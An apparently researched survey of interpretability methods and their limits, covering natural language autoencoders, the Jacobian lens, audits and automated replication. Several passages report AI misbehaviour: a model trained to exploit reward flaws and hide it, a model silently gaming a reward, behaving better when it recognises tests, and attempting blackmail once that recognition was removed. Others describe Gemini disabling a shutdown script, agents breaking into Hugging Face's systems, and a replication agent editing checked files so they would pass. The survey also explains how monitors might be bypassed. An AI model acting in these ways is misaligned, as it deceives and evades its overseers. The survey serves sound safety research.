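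In input synthesis, the agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This goes beyond finding a pattern in existing examples because the researchers changed the input and observed the neuron's response. But the test could succeed even if the description covers only one of several things that make the neuron fire.

Simulation comes closest to testing the neuron's effect. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the simulated activations reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be reversed, the simulated activations would reverse about 0.058.

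### Predicting when a neuron fires and showing what it causes

Even a perfect simulation would not explain what a neuron causes. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

neuron's contribution = activation · w

The description supplies only the activation, while the vector w comes from the model's own weights. A description could therefore predict the activation at every token without mentioning which words w makes more probable. Hayes and colleagues left the same gap when they replaced heads' attention patterns with programs but kept the original OV matrices.

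Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from neurons' output vectors instead. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they translated these vectors into words and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by what activates it, this neuron looks polysemantic, and an existing automatic description of when it activates does not mention the name.

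In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with older findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because those studies counted the inputs, while Shone and Dunlap count the concepts a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron that adds "John" on one prompt and something unrelated on another would still pass their test.

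They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. So if ablating one neuron does no harm, that doesn't show the neuron has no role, just as it didn't for a name mover head. The neurons involved in a fact generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Detection depends on when neurons fire and steering depends on what they output, so success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

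### Objections to the sparsity result

Goodfire's 7.8% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
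| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Accounting for a prediction takes a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises. The share is useful for judging how selective a model is, and the number for estimating how much a researcher would have to read. At 286,000 neurons per token, the whole computation would not be easy to follow even with accurate labels.

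The 7.8% also excludes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai found that keeping 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together.

An expert's neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective partly because the router sends them similar tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the explanation may not apply there.

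None of this tests Cammarata's claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of that claim. The post invites Goodfire to respond, but no reply appears beneath it.

Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), accepts much of Goodfire's work but questions the texts used in such tests. It points out that one original aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description can be accurate on ordinary text and fail on the unusual prompts that produce such behaviour. Rare modes, like the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes, contribute little to an average score, but one of them could be the mode that matters on an unusual prompt.

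## Claims that put a model's activations into words

Researchers describe a neuron or an attention head by what it responds to or causes. They also make claims about what a model represents at a particular moment, without saying what any component does. For example, they may report that Claude "believes" it is in a test, or that it has already chosen "rabbit" as the next rhyme.

The model may not use the information that the activation contains, just as it may not use the information that a probe finds. It may also represent the concept of testing only because the conversation is about tests. Researchers have to show more than the presence of a concept to support a claim about what the model believes.

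### Natural language autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders turn an activation into a list of features, which somebody then has to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary text. Their method, which Anthropic published in May, trains two language models together:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives one residual-stream activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a few short paragraphs about the activation.
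2. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model's layers up to the one that supplied the activation, reads only this text and outputs a vector.
3. Training moves the reconstructor's vector closer to the original activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that lead to a close match.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

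If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The explanations thus began as imitations of one model's guesses about another, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

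### Why a good reconstruction can come with false text

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* points out that nobody can directly check an explanation of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training instead compares the original activation with one reconstructed from the explanation, so the reward does not depend on whether the explanation is true.

The two models could, for example, develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

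False details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. A mistake like this can still help the reconstructor, because the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty indicates the right subject. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

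Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks used claims about the input text, which a grader can read, so they don't establish how often claims about the model's reasoning are true.

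The verbalizer can also add conclusions that the activation does not contain. Suppose an activation represents only an email about an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude, it might draw the inference Claude would draw from those details and write that the scenario looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely when the verbalizer is given a single activation instead of the whole conversation, but they cannot trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence.

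They also ran five tests in which they already knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved with training in all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, Opus 4.6's score on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful for comparing stages of training but do not show that the method finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

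### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote anything in that language, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt included the word "vodka", but "Russian" appeared in the explanations before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

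This led the team to suspect training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The team later found such examples, which are strong corroboration because the verbalizer had no part in producing them. They support the proposed cause of the behaviour more than they support the wording of any one explanation. Retraining the model without them would test that cause more directly.

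In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that answer. This account was supported by an attribution graph, in which a feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's "ends in 92". The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, but not that it had planned to deceive. The graph does not test the part about deception.

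Researchers can also edit an explanation, use the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors, and add the difference to the model's residual stream. At a point where Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The intervention worked about half the time. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more probable.

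A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to describe a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects how the model responds to the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

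### Measuring a suspicion the model does not mention

Models that recognise a safety test may behave better in it than they would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and counted the conversation as "aware" if a grader found a clear reference to a test in any of the explanations.

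On 10 of 16 evaluations, this measure flagged more than 5% of conversations as showing awareness of being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Text describing a model's activations can therefore identify the topic correctly without showing that the model believes it is being tested.

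Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the team changed things that should affect it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. Adding a separately derived "this is a test" direction to the activations raised the measure, and subtracting the direction lowered it. These results support comparing conditions, but not treating the percentage as a degree of belief. If 50 tokens are checked per conversation, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per token would flag about 5% of conversations. The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model openly stated.

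The method did help AI agents discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Agents with the autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, since the text from a later layer's autoencoder mentioned individual flaws but not the idea that connected them. The method did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

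### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other method of 2026 produces a list of single words, and a formula determines the list. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked what each direction in a middle layer would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. To find out, they calculated how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final stream at that position and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

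J_ℓ = average of ∂(final stream at t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ and position t), for t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here h is the activation, "norm" is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Because J_ℓ is an average over contexts, a direction that produces a word in one unusual context contributes little to it. Another variant of the logit lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this variant tends to give the answer early and miss the steps before it.

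On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* demonstrates the readout for the same question on Qwen, an open model.

The lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction, so it can also be used to intervene. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in intermediate in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

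Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers use "spider" to work out the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues had defined the lens directions by their effect on output, so these directions were also likely to look important. The researchers therefore built a separate probe for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts that imply it. They split each probe into a part that a few lens directions can express, which they call the J-space part, and a remainder.

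| What they swapped, on 90 prompts | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe (roughly 10–15% of its variance) | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of the effect came from a small part of the vector, which is another reason not to rely on the reconstruction scores of natural language autoencoders. A reconstruction could explain 70% of an activation's variance and still misrepresent the part that determines the answer.

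### The same readout with and without a causal role

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with different tasks and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" at the question's tokens. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task.

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo, where the model had named Gabriel García Márquez |
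| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still the right answer |

The readout alone shows only that the model had a representation of "Spanish" that it could put into words. The swap shows that this representation determined the answer in the first two tasks and had little or no role in the others. A word's absence from the readout is just as ambiguous. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the count, number words appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

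The most consequential of these tests reuses the blackmail scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for these words and about 25 similar ones. The share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180.

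Unlike the readout, this result supports the stronger claim that representations of artificiality helped prevent blackmail in this scenario. But the experiment compared the altered model with an unaltered one, so it does not show how often removing 30 unrelated directions would have had the same effect. The altered model still declined to blackmail in 93% of cases, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising a test.

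The Jacobian lens may be less useful on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the plain logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is evidence against the Jacobian lens being a general improvement, but it does not undermine the swaps in the Claude models, because those test the directions by their effects.

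Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a refinement called the J++ lens. The original lens averages all positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out spurious words. In their tests, the J++ lens showed intermediate steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

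Both lenses need only one matrix per layer, which makes them candidates for activation monitoring, which means reading a model's internal state while it works to catch problems that its output does not reveal. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that monitoring a small set of words adds almost no overhead while a model generates text. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a conversation. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaking does, so fraud could occur without the monitor ever showing the word "fraud".

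### Two laboratories change their aims

Both of Anthropic's methods can help an auditor who does not know how the model works. Two of the largest interpretability teams now prioritize this kind of usefulness.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it learned more about what they could do from specific tasks than from reconstruction scores. Nanda summarises the results in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that autoencoders were good for generating unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team also lists self-repair as one of the obstacles.

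The other reason is that newer models show behaviour worth investigating directly. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Researchers subtracted a direction, calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Some investigations don't need access to activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

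Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks on outside systems, in which the main question is often what led the model to act. It will continue some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

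Neither statement argues that full reverse-engineering is impossible. The DeepMind team calls it one bet among several and asks researchers to judge it by its results on tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that once a team measures progress by tasks, work on those tasks displaces work on understanding. It cites natural language autoencoders as a method that serves neither tasks nor understanding, because they can invent the reasoning they are supposed to monitor. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimise for a substitute task, the further it may drift from the real goal. The DeepMind team acknowledges this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it should lie.

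The best argument for continuing with reverse-engineering is that it can help predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. Researchers used the bracket circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model to predict a mistake on long lists before they had looked for one. They could not have predicted it from a task score. But the DeepMind team sees no sign that weight-sparse training will become cheap enough for leading systems. Whether to continue depends largely on whether partial methods that work on today's models will keep working on later ones, and neither side has shown whether they will.

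In these laboratories' results, the claim that a tool is useful is separate from any claim about the model's mechanism. Researchers can measure whether a tool helps auditors find a hidden goal without knowing why it works, and its success does not show how the model works. For example, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that steering Sonnet 4.5 along several directions completely stopped it from mentioning tests but did not lead it to commit blackmail. Although these directions were equally successful at stopping the mentions, they must have changed different things inside the model.

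## How to check a published claim

A reader can judge a claim about how a model works by asking eight questions, each of which guards against a different overstatement.

| Question | Overstatement it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Which model, and which inputs? | A result from one model and one type of prompt becomes a statement about "language models" |
| 2. Which unit? | Evidence about a direction or a token position becomes a claim about a head or a whole mechanism |
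| 3. What did the researchers change, and to what? | Readable information passes for information the model uses, or the effect of a strange replacement value passes for the loss of information |
| 4. Which measure? | An effect on one measure becomes an effect on behaviour in general |
| 5. Which controls? | The chosen component gets the credit for an effect that any similar change would produce |
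| 6. What share of the effect does the claim explain? | A partial cause becomes "the mechanism" |
| 7. Which rival explanations did the researchers test? | A description that fits the results becomes the only one that could |
| 8. Are the weights and code public? | A result that nobody else can repeat passes for an established one |

The order of the questions matters because later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, the answer to question 6 means little without the answers to questions 1 to 4.

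*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) shows how much the measure and the controls can matter. Earlier researchers had identified four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen gave the model sentences such as "The woman by the window is" and forced the four heads to attend from the verb only to "window". They then checked whether the model preferred "dusty", which suits a window, to "amused", which suits a woman. On their scale, 1 means the model treats "woman" as the subject and 0 means it treats "window" as the subject. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the heads have some influence, but the model still mostly gets the subject right.

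Timkey and Linzen also intervened on random sets of four other heads and compared the effects over 100,000 resamples. On pairs of words like "dusty" and "amused", the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of resamples, above the 5% cutoff. On the scores of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, below the cutoff. Someone who reported only the second measure could have claimed that the original heads have a special role in GPT-2's grammar. Timkey and Linzen report both and call the evidence mixed.

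A control can also show that an experiment supports one claim in a paper but not another. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes "gather" heads and "aggregate" heads. Zeroing the aggregate heads hurt the model's predictions more than zeroing the same number of random heads in each layer. Zeroing the gather heads did not, so the ablation supports a causal role only for the aggregate heads.

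A high faithfulness score does not rule out rival explanations. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six programs that search for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. One of them found a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score under zero ablation, but none of its top heads were in the published circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness, even when both are the same size and come from the same search method.

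Public code helps only if it runs. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had an AI agent rerun 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. Many failures were ordinary faults such as missing packages, and failing a check in one of three runs was enough to count, so the figure does not mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Some problems were more serious, such as a project by human researchers that lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper.

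### A worked example

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, January 2026) examines how language models answer multiple-choice questions. A model has to work out which option is right and then give that option's letter. Wong and colleagues conclude that models commit to an option once they have read the whole list, and link it to its letter only when they are about to answer.

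Wong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The inputs were 2,365 four-option school science questions and 100 prompts that state an object's colour and then ask for it. All use the same layout, which ends with "Answer: (". A claim about "language models" is therefore too broad, and the paper lists the small selection of models and prompts among its limitations.

The study intervenes on the residual stream at certain tokens, mainly the line breaks after the options and the tokens of "Answer: (", but not on heads or MLPs. It can therefore show where information is present and where changing it affects the output, but not which components choose an option or find its letter.

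The evidence for early commitment comes from probes, which change nothing in the model. In the middle layers, a probe at the line break after the last option identified the correct option. Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters without retraining the probe. At that line break, it still identified the correct option's place in the list, but not its new letter. In late layers, close to the answer, it identified the letter instead of the place.

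To test whether the model uses this information, they patched the part of the activation that the probe reads. They made the corrupted prompts by swapping either the letters or the contents of two options. Patching after the last option had a negligible effect on the answer, but patching at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer, had a large effect.

The paper's "faithfulness" measure is a recovery score for only one logit, that of the correct letter in the clean prompt. Unlike a logit difference, it would also rise if a patch raised the logits of all four letters equally.

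Reassigning the letters was a good control, and so was keeping each question's options together when splitting the data into training and test sets. But Wong and colleagues did not compare their patches with random directions of the same size, or test whether their probes could learn random labels.

The early signal that identifies the winning option explains almost none of the answer, but a single direction for "this option is correct" at the line break after each option explains much more. Wong and colleagues patched this direction in two ways, matching options between the two prompts either by letter or by content.

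| Recovery from patching the "correct" direction | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, contents exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, contents exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Options matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

They take the contrast between the rows as a sign that the direction is tied to the letter. A simpler account, that the direction records only whether an option is correct and not its letter, could also explain the contrast. Suppose white is the right answer, the clean prompt lists "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and the corrupted prompt swaps the two words. Matching by letter marks grey, option A in the corrupted prompt, as correct, which should change the answer to A. Matching by content marks white as correct, which it already was, so little should change.

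The study's results for whole activations suggest another rival explanation, which is that the model may link each option to its letter while reading the list and look up the right letter only at the end. When two options swapped letters between prompts, patching the whole activation after each option, matched by content, gave a recovery of 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. Only the option's letter differed between the prompts, while its words, place and correctness stayed the same, so the activation seems to carry the letter already.

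The paper also describes the early probe as predicting sometimes the correct option and sometimes the option the model chooses, which differ whenever the model is wrong. A probe that finds the correct option even on questions the model gets wrong would be detecting information about the correct answer rather than the model's commitment to an answer. The model may still use the early signal even though the patch failed, because the same information may be available at other tokens.

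Both models have public weights, so anyone can run these further tests. The code link leads to a placeholder with a promise to release the code after peer review.

Stated only as strongly as the evidence allows, the main claim is that in two open models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on four-option questions in one layout, a probe can identify the correct option soon after the list, by its position rather than its letter. Patching what that probe reads has little effect at that point but a large effect just before the answer. Changing a direction for "this option is correct" at positions after individual options shifts the answer strongly in Llama and less in Qwen. The study does not establish when the model's choice becomes fixed or when the model links the option to a letter.

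### When the model is closed

If Wong and colleagues had studied a closed model, a careful reader could still have noticed most of these gaps, because a clear description is enough to answer the questions about inputs, units, replacement values and measures. But nobody outside the company could have filled the gaps by adding the random directions, recalculating the recovery with a logit difference, or checking the probe on the questions the model got wrong.

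It can be hard to tell even which model the researchers studied, because a company may study an early version or an internal setup. For example, Anthropic's experiment on a hidden reward for even numbers concerned a behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 that did not seem to occur through the company's public interface.

Most third-party evaluations rely on what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, in which evaluators can send prompts and read outputs but cannot inspect weights or activations. Outsiders can still test a claim's predictions about behaviour, such as that the model will make a mistake on long lists. They can also try the same method on an open model, as with the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, but this tests the method and not the claim about the closed model.

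Publication rules do not guarantee that readers can repeat a paper's experiments. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, does not require authors to release code. Its checklist, which appears in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), lists access to a hosted model among the acceptable ways to make results reproducible. With a hosted model, readers can repeat a test of outputs, but they can repeat an ablation only if the host lets them change activations.

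Companies have security reasons for refusing deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who can see activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. To reduce the risk, it suggests providing access through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or having evaluators work on site. If an interface let outsiders read and overwrite activations, they could repeat most of the interventions on heads and features.

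Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps in three kinds of audit. They trained small networks as auditors and varied the networks' access, number of queries and size.

- To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the model's internals.
- To catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, access was decisive.
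- To detect lies by four open language models, only the first hidden layer the auditor received, the one nearest the output, was crucial.

Auditors can sometimes make up for limited access to a model with more data. But these audits concern the model's behaviour or its developer's honesty. Queries cannot directly show the effect of removing one attention head, no matter how many the auditors run.

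On-site access can also come with tight restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

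### Disclosing assumptions

Regardless of access, researchers could fill some gaps in published claims by stating what their conclusions assume. Lin and Liu checked 30 interpretability papers for such statements and report that none had a section on identification assumptions. They also report that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that the claim needs. The count depends on whether disagreements between the two people who coded the papers are settled strictly or leniently.

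These counts are weaker than they look because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit of 10 papers is better evidence, since it included searches of the main text and also found no such section. However, one person coded it, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random. The two coders of the larger set had a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) of only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a score for them. The audit also contains at least one factual error, since it attributes Anthropic's 2023 work on features to GPT-2 when that work used a one-layer model.

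Under the strict rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction substituted a score for assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known warnings about misleading patches have made activation patching researchers more careful.

They propose that conferences add a rule to their submission checklists. A paper should:

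1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

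They apply the rule to the name circuit in GPT-2 small. One assumption they list is that the circuit contains every path the model uses for the task, but the circuit did badly on the hardest version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Under the rule, Wang and colleagues would have had to report this as a failed assumption and explain what it meant for their main claim.

Lin and Liu answer three objections to their disclosure rule. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that the field is too young for formal disclosure. They reply that they only ask authors to state what their interventions already require, without imposing a particular theory of causation. The third, that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, is harder to answer. Lin and Liu propose giving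 reviewers guidance on telling real assumptions from filler, which depends on reviewers having the time and expertise to do so.

### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues argue that review should continue after publication. Much useful criticism never becomes a paper. For example, one researcher retested the name circuit with a stricter method and reported in a forum comment that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. Comments like this are easy to lose, so Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for critiques, replications and negative results, where researchers would also debate guidelines and revise them as methods change. Reviewers would build public portfolios of their work, since checking other people's results currently brings little reward.

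The platform is only a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on users it does not yet have. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. In their invented example, a hospital wants to know which parts of a model recognise signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. The auditors confirm that the corrupted prompts are realistic, reproduce the main plots and find similar effects. The study would have passed a checklist that didn't ask about the measure, but the auditors then notice that it measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

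The eight questions at the start of this section have the same weakness. A paper can answer all of them clearly and still be wrong, for example because nobody thought of the correct alternative explanation.

Checking only the text makes false assurance more likely. Lan and colleagues demonstrate a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a list. When Bai and colleagues tested an AI evaluator without letting it run code, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

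### Automated replication

AI agents can rerun experiments much faster than people. In Bai and colleagues' study, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-generated research and about an hour for human projects. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 they missed. But in early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass.

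A replication by an AI agent can also look successful because the agent's training data included the published result. Bai and colleagues checked one agent's attempt to replicate the name circuit. The agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the published account, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The researchers suspect that the agent was repeating what it had learned in training.

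Haklay and colleagues tested for such recall by asking Claude Opus 4.1 about the name circuit without letting it run experiments or search the web. It listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and most of the other published heads, with their roles. GPT-5, which they used to grade the explanations, also recalled parts of the circuit, but with several mistakes. Claude's recall was not obvious from its work as the agent, because it did not mention that it recognised the task, usually avoided the published terms and still got some heads wrong.

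To find out how much the agent relied on memory, researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so it did not rely on memory alone. Its steady accuracy at lower levels of noise is ambiguous, because the agent may have been remembering the answer or may still have been able to see the pattern. A system that received a fixed set of results and could not design its own experiments did about as well as the agent.

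Agents can also guess published findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about a less famous circuit, which tracks what is in each of several boxes, Claude said it did not know the findings but then described an algorithm much like the published one.

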